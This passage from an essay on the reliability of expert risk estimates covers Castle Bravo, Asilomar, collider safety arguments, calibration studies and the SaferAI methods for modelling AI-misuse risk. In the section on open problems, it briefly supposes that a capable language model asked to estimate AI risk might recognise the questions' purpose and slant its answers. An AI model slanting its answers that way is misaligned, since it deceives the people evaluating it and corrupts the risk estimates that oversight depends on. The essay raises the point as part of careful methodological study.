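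Rutherford was denying that a technology was possible. Popper's argument applies most strongly to such a denial, because whether it is right depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb had the much easier task of using established physics to predict the energy of a device they had built themselves.

The United States tested the Bravo bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, an online reference work, the designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and gave a range of 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons. Fallout contaminated inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

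The error was about the fuel, a compound of lithium and heavy hydrogen. Only 40% of the lithium was lithium-6 (Brookings, *Castle Bravo*), which the designers counted on to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. They treated the rest, lithium-7, as if it would contribute almost nothing. But the fast neutrons in the explosion broke up lithium-7 too, which produced much more tritium. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) attributes most of the bomb's energy to lithium-7.

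The predicted range of 4 to 8 megatons presumably allowed for uncertainty about the quantities in the designers' model, but it could not allow for a reaction that the model left out. The actual yield was almost twice the upper end of the range. The range was misleading even though it seemed honest and the experts had strong reason to be careful, since people lived downwind.

Konopinski and his colleagues guarded against error better than the Bravo team did, because they calculated an upper limit instead of a best estimate. Calculating the size of the explosion with all the lithium taking part would have warned the Bravo team. However, an upper limit can be too low if it leaves out a process. The 1946 report covered collisions between nitrogen nuclei, protons striking nitrogen, and the products of those reactions. By mentioning less simple kinds of burning, Konopinski and his colleagues acknowledged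 that this list might be incomplete.

### Recombinant DNA

In the 1970s, biologists faced a possible catastrophe and had no calculation that could put a limit on the risk. They had learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, and some feared that a bacterium carrying foreign genes might escape from a laboratory and spread disease. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* notes that the people doing this work were largely biochemists, who had less experience than microbiologists in handling dangerous organisms.

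*Trust in Science* describes a 1974 letter in which a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to suspend two kinds of experiment. One kind put genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins into DNA that copies itself. The other combined such self-copying DNA with DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer. The group did not estimate the probability of disaster, and probably no one could have. They argued that the harm was conceivable, that nobody knew how likely it was, and that scientists would lose little by pausing.

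Francis Black of Yale, however, had argued at an earlier meeting about the hazards of tumour viruses that safety measures would slow cancer research and that scientists should accept some risk, even if five or ten people died, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. Black was weighing the deaths of a few laboratory workers against the lives that faster research could save. That comparison is much harder to make when the possible accident is an epidemic of unknown size.

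The scientists kept to the pause until February 1975, when they met lawyers, physicians and journalists at the Asilomar conference centre in California. The conference partly lifted the ban, but experimenters had to plan for containment from the start and match its strength to the estimated risk. According to *CRISPR as agent*, the closing statement set out four levels of physical containment. The conference also recommended biological barriers, such as bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The risk estimates were informed guesses that ranked the experiments but did not measure how dangerous any of them was.

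*Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes how European and American biologists worked together to relax the guidelines of the US National Institutes of Health. The December 1978 version suggested that anyone who wanted special precautions should have to show they were necessary, whereas Berg's group had asked for a halt in 1974 solely because the risks were unknown.

Researchers have since spliced genes in enormous numbers of experiments, and drug companies use altered bacteria to make insulin. No epidemic has followed. While the strict rules were in force, nobody could tell from this record whether the danger had been imaginary or the containment had worked. The record became more informative once laboratories were doing similar work with weaker containment. Relaxing the rules in steps gave biologists the feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skill, while a mistake might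 still have been small. Nobody could have tested the risk of atmospheric ignition gradually in this way. The record covers only the experiments that biologists carried out, so it doesn't show that the ones they continued to forbid would have been harmless.

### Colliders and cosmic rays

Particle physicists met a similar fear when they built two large machines for smashing particles together: the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which began work at Brookhaven in New York State in 2000, and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which CERN started up near Geneva in 2008. Critics worried about three possible disasters:

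- The vacuum of space might not be in its lowest energy state, and a collision could tip it into a lower one. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.
- A collision could create a "strangelet", a clump of an unfamiliar form of matter that might convert every nucleus it touched, until it had converted the whole Earth.
- A collision could create a tiny black hole that sank into the Earth and consumed it.

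Physicists answered that collisions like those in a collider already happen in nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, constantly strike the Earth, the Moon and the stars, many with more energy than any collider can reach. Since the Moon is still there, they argued, such collisions must be harmless. This kind of argument is better than Bethe's calculation in one respect, because it doesn't require anyone to know what the collisions produce.

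The Moon's survival under cosmic-ray bombardment is weaker evidence that colliders are safe than it first appears. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, whatever it creates keeps most of the ray's speed and may pass straight through. In a collider, two beams meet head on, so some of the products may be almost at rest and could stay in the Earth.

Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz filled the gap for strangelets in 1999 with an analysis that became part of RHIC's safety case. They considered cosmic rays that collide with one another in open space. Magnetic fields in the galaxy would slow any strangelets produced there, new stars would absorb them, and dangerous strangelets would make those stars explode. Astronomers know roughly how often stars explode, so the rate of dangerous strangelets can't be high. They concluded that the chance of disaster was below 2 in a billion for each year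 RHIC ran.

In 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found another gap in the safety case. The Earth's survival can't count as evidence of safety in the ordinary way, because people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. They corrected for this by using the date the Earth formed. If natural collisions often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early in the universe, when there had been less time for such a disaster. The Earth formed fairly late, and from this they derived a limit on the risk of less than one in a trillion per year. Specialists had overlooked the flaw, and correcting it made the risk look smaller.

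For the LHC, the main worry was black holes. Most physicists expected any that formed to evaporate at once by Hawking radiation, a process that follows from widely accepted theory but that no one has observed. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano replied in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008) with three arguments, each of which matters only if the one before it fails. Ord and colleagues set them out as follows:

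1. Several different physical theories imply that such black holes would decay quickly.
2. If they didn't decay, cosmic rays would also be making long-lived black holes. Those with an electric charge would get stuck in the Earth, and the Earth has come to no harm. Only black holes that quickly lost their charge could fly through the Earth when cosmic rays made them and yet be dangerous when a collider did, and present theory suggests that a black hole that can't decay can't shed its charge either.
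3. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either grow so slowly that the Earth would reach the end of its natural life first, or grow fast enough to destroy certain stars.

The third argument accounts for speed by using white dwarfs and neutron stars, the extremely dense remains of burnt-out stars. A white dwarf packs roughly the mass of the Sun into a ball the size of the Earth. Such a dense body would stop even a fast neutral black hole, which would then consume it in far less time than the observed ages of these stars. Old white dwarfs also avoid the problem that Tegmark and Bostrom noticed, because astronomers would have survived to notice if they were missing.

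Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no risk of any significance, but they published no probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. It argues that such a small estimate is not robust, because the chance that the estimate is wrong must be far greater than the estimate itself.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

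Ord and colleagues turned this objection into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. If X happens, it happens either with A true or with A false, so

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

The chance that two things are both true is the chance of one, multiplied by the chance of the other given the first. Hence

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A),

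where P(X | A) means the probability of X if A is true. A safety report supplies only P(X | A), since no argument can fully allow for its own failure. The reader wants P(X), and needs the other quantities to get it.

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. It looks solid, so a reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 if the report is flawed. The case where the report is sound adds 0.999 × 10⁻⁹, or about one in a billion, to the reader's overall estimate. The case where it is flawed adds 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance of a flaw. Even if the report's figure were 10⁻⁴⁰, the total would still be one in a million.

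Ord and colleagues estimated how often careful arguments are flawed, starting with how often journals retract papers. In a large medical database the raw rate was about 6 in 100,000, but a statistical model suggested that it would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat this as a lower limit on serious flaws, since papers whose errors go unnoticed aren't retracted. To estimate how often people make arithmetic errors, they looked at hospitals, where staff get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong although lives depend on them. Allowing for the greater care of risk analysts, they suggest an error rate of around 1 in 1,000 for each simple calculation. Even if each of the roughly 30 steps in the RHIC strangelet analysis had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times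 the risk that the analysis reported.

These are rough proxies. Neither medical papers nor drug charts resemble a collider safety review that hostile readers have combed for mistakes. An error may also leave the conclusion standing, as the one at RHIC did. Ord and colleagues suggest a more careful estimate that splits the question in three. For an argument to be sound, its theory must be adequate (T), the model must apply the theory adequately to the case (M) and the calculations must be correct (C), so that

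P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C).

Castle Bravo was a failure of the model. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was a failure of theory, because nobody in his day knew that radioactivity heats the planet from within. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 through an error in calculation, when one team's software used imperial units and another's expected metric ones. Separating these three kinds of failure helps an analyst see what might go wrong, but there are no good statistics for failures of model or theory. Model uncertainty, in the broad sense that covers all three, therefore limits how small a probability anyone can justifiably state.

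P(X | not A), the risk if the argument fails, is harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues concede that hardly anyone would claim to know it for the LHC. The answer depends heavily on this value, as a few variations on the example show. In each row, the reported risk is one in a billion and the report has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed.

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
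| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

They tried to get around this by working backwards from an acceptable level of risk. The end of the Earth would have killed at least 6.5 billion people in 2008. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from an experiment, the chance of disaster must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if there was only a 1 in 10,000 chance that the LHC's safety argument was flawed, the chance of disaster if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overconfident to assume the chance was that low without further argument.

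A defender of the LHC can answer that a flaw in the safety argument removes a reason to believe the collider is safe but gives no reason to believe it is dangerous. To destroy the Earth, the collider would still have to make black holes, which requires speculative physics, and the black holes would have to last and then grow quickly. Someone who considers each of these unlikely could reasonably put the risk well below 0.15%. But that estimate would rest on a new argument, which may have its own flaws, and no longer on the published number. The formula is more useful for showing that a tiny probability is unjustified than for finding the right one.

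Some tiny probabilities can still be trusted. People can be sure that a lottery ticket has less than a one-in-a-million chance of the jackpot, because the theory is simple and the organisers test it at every draw. Independent arguments can also support a very low estimate. If two arguments for safety each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. In practice, such arguments often share assumptions. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that an error in basic physics would undermine both, adding more arguments built on the same physics cannot bring the chance that they all fail below 1 in 10,000.

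The correction raises very low estimates and lowers estimates close to certainty, because in each case almost all the alternatives lie in that direction. Someone who is 99.9999% sure that AI will destroy humanity is claiming as much confidence in their own reasoning as someone who puts the chance at one in a million.

Most published estimates for AI lie between those extremes. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which argues that even a low chance of an enormous disaster deserves attention, notes that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny. Ord and colleagues say that allowing for error makes little difference to moderate estimates, perhaps changing 10% to 10.001%. That holds only if the argument behind the estimate is almost certainly sound, which nobody can claim for arguments about transformative AI. Suppose a forecaster's argument implies a 10% risk and has a 30% chance of being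 flawed. The chance that the argument is sound contributes 7 percentage points to the overall risk, and the chance that it is flawed contributes between 0 and 30, so the overall risk could be between 7% and 37%. For AI, not knowing the risk if the argument is flawed makes the estimate vague without clearly raising or lowering it.

### What famous cases can show

These cases are not a random sample, so they can't show how often scientists are wrong about untested dangers. Physicists were right about the atmosphere and, so far as anyone can tell, about the colliders, and biologists' worst fears did not come true, but the Bravo team and Rutherford were wrong. People remember the atmosphere and the colliders because the whole world was at stake, and Bravo and Rutherford because the experts were so wrong. For each mistaken dismissal like Rutherford's, there may have been a hundred correct ones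 that nobody quotes. Calculating an error rate would require a list of all the occasions on which scientists judged an untested danger.

A single case can still refute a general claim. Bravo shows that capable specialists can leave out the most important reaction even when the physics is established and the stakes are high. RHIC shows that a safety argument can pass expert review with a gap in it.

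The good outcomes are harder to interpret. If a thousand planets each carried out an experiment with a 50% chance of destroying the planet, historians on the roughly five hundred that remained would all find that the experiment had gone well. Their records would look the same as if it had been harmless. Errors that cause smaller disasters do appear in the record, because people survive to report them. The Bravo fallout, for example, killed a man but left many witnesses.

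But survivors can check the reasons people gave at the time. Physicists later measured in the laboratory how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, and they would have got the same result if no one had ever exploded a bomb. Those measurements are better evidence that the air was never at risk of igniting than the fact that it didn't ignite.

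## How well experts' confidence matches known answers

To estimate how often experts are wrong, researchers need many expert judgements and the right answers. Measurements of physical constants provide both. For more than a century, physicists have published values for the speed of light, the charge of the electron and other constants, usually with a range of error. Later measurements are so much more precise that they can serve as the right answers.

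### Physical constants

In *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) compared old measurements and recommended values with the values physicists later accepted. They found that physicists had consistently underestimated their errors, so the published ranges missed the later values too often.

For example, the American physicist Raymond Birge began in 1929 to combine the best available measurements into recommended values, as Grégis (2019) recounts in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*. His 1929 value for the speed of light was 299,796 kilometres per second, plus or minus 4. In 1941, after a decade of new experiments, he revised it to 299,776, again plus or minus 4. The accepted value today is 299,792.458, which is within the stated error of his first value but differs from his second by about four times the stated error. Several experiments in the 1930s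 had produced results that were too low, and their agreement made the wrong value look secure.

Henrion and Fischhoff linked the record on physical constants to laboratory findings in psychology. When people in experiments give ranges that they are 98% sure contain the answer to a factual question, the answer falls outside 20 to 40% of the time, rather than the expected 2%. Physicists have an advantage over these volunteers because they base much of their range on repeated readings. They need judgement mainly to estimate systematic errors, which shift every reading the same way, as a badly set clock does. A forecast about transformative AI cannot draw on such readings, so the record on physical constants probably makes expert judgement look more reliable than it is.

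Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, ran a much larger test with 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in physics, medicine and other fields. He compared measurements of the same quantity with each other, so he didn't need to know the true value. If two teams report x₁ ± u₁ and x₂ ± u₂, their disagreement in units of their combined uncertainty is

z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²).

For example, 80 ± 3 and 100 ± 4 differ by 20 and their combined uncertainty is 5, so z is 20/5, or 4. If the teams judged their uncertainties correctly and the errors follow the normal bell curve, z should exceed 2 in about one comparison in twenty and almost never exceed 5.

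| | z above 1 | z above 2 | z above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from the bell curve | 32% | 4.6% | 0.00006% |
| Medical research | 47% | 18% | 2.0% |
| Particle physics | 41% | 16% | 2.4% |
| Physical constants | 42% | 22% | 7.8% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 58% | 35% | 12% |

Small disagreements were only somewhat more common than they should have been, but very large ones were tens of thousands of times more common, and about 200,000 times more common in comparisons between laboratories. Someone who checked only the small disagreements would think that scientists judge their uncertainty fairly well.

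Results disagreed the most in the comparisons between laboratories, where each laboratory measured the same sample without knowing the expected answer or the others' results. One reason may be that researchers in other fields know what answer to expect and look harder for mistakes when they don't get it, which makes published results agree better than they should. Bailey attributes large disagreements to mistakes and to influences that nobody had thought of. At CERN's electron collider, measurements of one particle's mass were off for years because current leaking from a nearby railway disturbed the magnets. More data would not have removed this error, and no one could have included it in the stated range before discovering it.

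Physicists could avoid most misses by publishing wider ranges, and Grégis asks whether they should put safety before precision in this way. But a later result can more easily contradict a narrow range, and the contradiction may lead someone to find a source of error, such as a leaking current.

### Tetlock's political experts

Philip Tetlock tested forecasts based on judgement alone. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he recruited 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on political and economic trends, and collected their forecasts from the mid-1980s until 2003. Most questions had three possible outcomes, such as a country's defence spending rising, falling or staying about the same. The experts gave a probability for each outcome, about 82,000 probabilities in all.

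Tetlock compared the experts' forecasts with those of simple rules. One rule gave each of the three outcomes the same chance, which he likened to a chimpanzee throwing darts. Others assumed that things would stay as they were or that the latest trend would continue. On the whole, the experts did little better than the equal-chance rule and worse than the rules that extrapolated trends. About 15% of the outcomes they called impossible happened, and about a quarter of those they called certain did not. The experts did beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates who had read short briefings, so knowledge helped up to a point. More specialized knowledge seemed to make little difference, since specialists were hardly more accurate in their own field than experts from other fields who followed the news.

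Tetlock found that experts' thinking style predicted their accuracy better than their credentials did. He used a questionnaire to place them on a scale between two types, hedgehogs and foxes, which he took from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs explain as much as they can with one big idea, while foxes draw on many ideas, change their minds more easily and doubt that politics follows any single law. Foxes were better calibrated and better at telling likely outcomes from unlikely ones. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range questions in their own speciality, apparently because they used their extra knowledge to support what they already believed.

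Some experts protested that they had been nearly right, or wrong only about the timing. Tetlock rescored the forecasts to allow for such excuses and for harder questions, which narrowed the gap between foxes and hedgehogs but generally didn't close it. Hedgehogs made more extreme forecasts, so the few people who foresaw a great upheaval were often hedgehogs, but they had also raised many false alarms.

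This finding gives some reason to discount an AI expert who derives everything from one principle, such as that intelligent systems seek power or that every technology spreads slowly. But it is an average over questions about elections, wars and economies. A theory that explains one subject very well can justify a hedgehog's confidence, as the laws of motion do for eclipses, but Tetlock's results suggest that nobody had such a theory of politics.

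### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started a forecasting tournament to test whether people could do better. One of the five competing teams was the Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Don Moore. Over four years its volunteers made more than a million forecasts on about 500 questions, such as whether a certain leader would lose office by a certain date. The organisers scored everyone with Brier scores and randomly assigned many volunteers to different working conditions to learn what improved forecasts.

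Selecting forecasters by their accuracy had a large effect. After the first year, the project named the most accurate 2% of its forecasters superforecasters. Most of them stayed near the top in the second year, whereas they would have fallen back towards the average if they had merely been lucky. According to *Superforecasting* (2015), by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, about 70% of superforecasters kept their rank from one year to the next.

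Training helped less, but it took under an hour. Forecasters learned to start from a reference class, average different estimates and watch for common biases, and in each year their Brier scores were 6 to 11% better than those of an untrained group. Working in teams that shared information and questioned one another's reasoning also helped, and Tetlock and Gardner report that in the first year teams were 23% more accurate than people working alone.

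The project then combined the forecasts by computer. It gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and pushed the average away from 50%. A common formula for this turns an average of p into

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ),

where a is a number above 1 that analysts fit to past questions. With a = 2, an average of 70% becomes 84%. Suppose five people each say 70% for different reasons. Someone who knew all five reasons would be more confident than any of them. But if all five had read the same article, the right answer would still be 70%, so the adjustment is hard to justify for AI forecasters who rely on the same few arguments.

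Most of the tournament's questions closed within a year, many within a few months. Tetlock and Gardner recall that in the earlier study, experts' accuracy had declined towards chance by about five years out. The Good Judgment Project therefore showed that some people are reliably good at forecasting events a few months ahead, and that practice with prompt scoring can make them better. The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament later asked superforecasters about human extinction by 2100, a horizon more than 80 times as long as that of a typical question in the project.

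### Cooke's classical model

Decision makers often can't wait to find out how accurate experts' judgments are. An engineer may need to know by next month how likely an old dam is to fail. The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed a solution, which he called the classical model, in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). The people running a study test each expert on questions from the field whose answers they know but the experts don't. They then use the results to decide how much weight to give each expert on the questions the study is meant to answer.

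For each question, the expert gives three numbers: a value the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a value it has a 95% chance of falling below. These numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals, to which the expert has given probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If the expert is perfectly calibrated, the true answers to 20 test questions will, on average, fall in the four intervals 1, 9, 9 and 1 times.

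The calibration score measures how far the actual counts depart from this. If pᵢ is the probability that the expert gave to interval i and sᵢ is the share of true answers that fell there, the discrepancy is

D = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ).

D is 0 for a perfect match. For a well-calibrated expert answering N questions, 2ND approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that such an expert would show a discrepancy at least as large as the one observed by chance. The following scores are for 20 questions.

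| True answers in the four intervals | Discrepancy D | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.04 | 0.62 |
| 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.31 | 0.006 |

The expert in the last row was surprised by 8 of the 20 answers instead of the expected 2. This much overconfidence is typical, and it reduces the score to almost zero.

Calibration alone would reward experts who give very wide ranges, so Cooke added an information score, which is higher for more concentrated answers. Suppose the plausible values run from 0 to 100, and let rᵢ be the share of that span covered by interval i. The information score is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ), averaged over the questions. An expert who gives 10, 50 and 90 scores 0.04, close to the 0 scored by someone who treats every value as equally likely, while one who gives 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15.

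An expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the information score, and experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. If the expert in the second row has an information score of 1 and the overconfident expert in the third row has a score of 2, their weights are 0.62 and 0.012. The better-calibrated expert therefore gets 98% of their combined weight, despite having half the information score. The organisers then take the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions for each question of interest.

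The obvious alternative to Cooke's performance weights is to weight all experts equally. Early comparisons favoured Cooke's weights, but many of them tested the weights on the same questions used to set them, which gave the weights an unfair advantage. In *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017), Abigail Colson and Cooke avoided this problem in a review of 33 studies that clients had commissioned between 2006 and 2015. They set the weights with 80% of the test questions in each study and scored the result on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that combined calibration and information. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that lopsided would occur about once in a thousand times.

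Performance weighting did better because its answers were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, though their calibration on new questions was somewhat worse. A client who mainly fears being surprised might reasonably prefer equal weights. Colson and Cooke had to use held-back test questions because the answers to the questions that clients paid for seldom became known.

### The IDEA protocol

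Cooke's model corrects for overconfidence after experts have answered. The IDEA protocol, which Victoria Hemming and colleagues described in a 2018 practical guide, is designed to improve the answers themselves. It is a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates in several rounds and see one another's answers between rounds. IDEA stands for the protocol's four stages: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate.

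1. Investigate. Each expert studies the question and the background material and answers alone, so that nobody simply follows the most senior person.
2. Discuss. The experts see everyone's answers and reasons, and a facilitator helps them to share evidence and find out where they have understood the question differently. They do not have to agree.
3. Estimate. Each expert privately gives a second answer, which may be the same as the first.
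4. Aggregate. The organisers combine the second answers, often with a simple average.

The first stage requires a question that everyone reads the same way. In October 2005, organisers of a meeting on bird flu asked experts how likely the H5N1 virus was to become an "efficient human-to-human transmitter" within three years. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the survey defined this as being able to pass through at least two generations of human infection. Without the definition, one expert might have pictured a few infected families and another a pandemic.

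For each quantity, experts give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, then state how confident they are that the truth lies between the two limits. Letting people choose their own confidence level seems to reduce overconfidence, compared with demanding a 90% range from the start. The organisers can then stretch all the ranges to a common level. If an expert's best guess is 100, with a range of 80 to 140 and 60% confidence, the limits of a 90% range are one and a half times as far from the best guess, at 70 and 160. This is only a rule of thumb, because it assumes that the range widens in proportion to the confidence level, whereas Bailey's results suggest that people are most likely to go wrong in the outer part of a range.

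### Estimating the risk of AI misuse

In December 2025 researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, published a set of papers that apply these methods to AI. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that developers should have to estimate actual harm, as nuclear operators do. At present they mostly measure what a model can do, which is only a source of risk. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a procedure in six steps:

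1. Choose scenarios by combining a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack.
2. Split each scenario into quantities that someone could estimate.
3. Estimate those quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose measurements of AI systems, such as test scores, that bear on each quantity.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI with a given score.
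6. Combine the answers into a probability distribution for the total harm.

In a cyberattack scenario, the yearly harm is the number of attackers multiplied by the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. In an invented example, 100 gangs that each make 10 attempts a year, with a 2% success rate and $500,000 of damage per success, cause $10 million of damage a year. If AI raised each factor by 50%, the damage would rise about fivefold, to $51 million. An analyst who overestimated every factor by 50% would also overestimate the damage about fivefold, because the errors multiply in the same way.

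For the fifth step, the organisers rank the tasks in a test of hacking skill by difficulty and pick about five of them. For each one, they ask the experts to imagine an AI that can reliably solve that task but nothing harder, and to estimate, for example, the chance that a criminal group with that AI could write a certain kind of malicious program. The answers link test scores to harm, so when a new model comes out, analysts can use its score to look up the estimated risk. The experts have hardly any examples to learn from when judging what a test score implies about a crime.

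Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the procedure to nine scenarios. Of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached, nine agreed to take part. The experts followed the IDEA protocol for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business, and superforecasters led the discussion. One round could require 50 estimates from each expert, and the whole process took weeks or months.

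Nobody knew the right answers, so the team looked for indirect signs of good judgement. An expert who disagrees with the rest of the group has some reason to be less sure, and should give a wider range. For each expert, the team calculated the correlation between the width of their ranges and their distance from the group's average. It varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts allowed for disagreement and others hardly did. But an expert who was justifiably confident, and right when the rest were wrong, would score badly on this measure. The experts did some calibration exercises as practice, but all nine counted equally in the final result, so the study didn't use Cooke's idea of giving more weight to experts who had shown they were well calibrated.

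To test whether experts notice bad numbers, the team gave one reviewer twelve baseline probabilities, three of which it had secretly falsified along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This shows that one specialist could spot planted errors in estimates of attacks without AI, where experience and statistics exist. It is weak evidence about estimates of what future AI will add.

For the other eight scenarios, the team used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, instead of human experts. They prompted it to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists and averaged the results. On the ransomware scenario, which had both human and model estimates, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities such as the number of attackers, its estimates were up to 70% lower. Multiplied together, these differences could make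 the humans' estimate of how much AI raised the total risk more than ten times the model's.

The model also made logical errors. It sometimes predicted that an AI able to solve a harder task would help attackers less, although the instructions stated that this AI could solve all the easier tasks too. In two scenarios it estimated that the best AI of 2025 would reduce total harm, partly because AI tools might mislead or slow down skilled attackers. Part of the drop was an artefact, because the baseline ranges were lopsided, with a small chance of very large losses, and the model often replaced them with narrow, symmetrical ranges, which lowered the average.

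The team found that AI raised the estimated harm in seven of the nine scenarios, but advised against basing decisions on the exact figures. The method is more useful for locating disagreement. Two experts who differ about the total risk can find that they disagree only about, say, how many new criminals AI would attract, and someone can then look for evidence about that.

### Problems that remain open

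*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 specialists discussed such methods. One of their main concerns was that useful estimates require people who know both the hazard and AI, and few people do. An expert on pathogens may not know what current models can do, and an AI researcher may not know which step in making a pathogen people usually fail at. Murray and colleagues expect the shortage to be worse for biology than for cybersecurity, which is closer to AI.

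The workshop considered two substitutes, superforecasters and language models. Superforecasters are well calibrated on general questions, but nobody has shown that they can judge how much a given AI skill would help with one step of a cyberattack. Language models are cheap to run and not subject to fatigue, but using them to estimate the danger of language models is circular. They may share the blind spots of the systems they are judging, and a more capable model might recognise the purpose of the questions and slant its answers. Close agreement with human experts would not show that the models' estimates are reliable, since the models have learned from what human experts write, and groups of experts have also disagreed with each other.

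A second group of problems concerns what a model leaves out. Analysts can cover only some of the ways things might go wrong, so several participants thought current totals work best as lower bounds. A lower bound can show that a danger deserves attention, but not that a system is safe. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the SaferAI method also doesn't fully cover extreme outcomes. Its ranges express uncertainty about the average harm, not about how bad a single year could be, so it probably underestimates risks that come mainly from rare disasters. They recommend modelling tail risks separately.

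Dependence between the factors is also hard to estimate. An AI that is good at writing malicious programs is probably good at hiding them too, so the chances of success at different steps rise together. Splitting a scenario into finer steps makes each question easier to answer but adds more pairs of factors that might be related. A model with 5 factors has 10 such pairs, and one with 10 factors has 45. Most current models assume that the factors are independent, because estimating every relationship would add more guesses than the experts could support.

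There are also no past AI catastrophes to check the totals against. Even for ordinary cyberattacks, records seldom show whether the attacker used AI, and as more attackers adopt it, analysts will lose the AI-free baseline they use to measure its effect. The workshop suggested checking parts of a model separately and comparing several models built on different assumptions. If the models produce different yearly damage totals but all rank one precaution above another, that ranking is more credible than any of the totals. It could still be wrong if the models share a mistaken assumption.

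### From answerable to unanswerable questions

All these methods extrapolate from questions with known answers to questions without them. This is reasonable when both kinds of question require the same knowledge. Volcanologists who advise on an eruption can take a test about past eruptions, and someone who misjudges those will probably misjudge the next. For transformative AI, the available test questions are about such things as next year's benchmark scores or the number of cyberattacks reported in a given month. Kahneman and Klein found that skill often fails to carry over to neighbouring tasks, so a good result on these questions does not by itself show that someone can forecast the rest of the century.

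A bad result is more informative than a good one. People who are overconfident about things they could have looked up give us reason to distrust their confidence about things nobody can look up. Doing well removes that reason but doesn't supply the missing knowledge. A well-calibrated expert with no relevant evidence should give very wide ranges, and Cooke's model would give the expert little weight because of them.

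Experiments can answer some questions that don't yet have known answers. Murray and colleagues propose publishing predictions before experiments in which people attempt hacking tasks with and without AI. If the experts' estimates for single steps proved accurate, their overall estimates would deserve more trust, at least for attacks made up of those steps. No comparable experiment exists for a loss of control over systems that nobody has built.

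Small probabilities are the hardest to test, even when answers arrive quickly. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events, and none of them happens. If the forecaster were calibrated, this would happen about 5% of the time, so it takes roughly 300 such forecasts with no events to give serious evidence that 1% was too high. Testing forecasts of one in a million in the same way would take about three million of them.

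## What surveys of AI researchers show

Nobody can yet score experts' forecasts about transformative AI for accuracy, but researchers can collect many of them and see how much they agree. A survey is direct evidence of what people in a field believe, but it is evidence about AI itself only if those people have good grounds for their beliefs and did not simply take them from one another.

### The AI Impacts surveys

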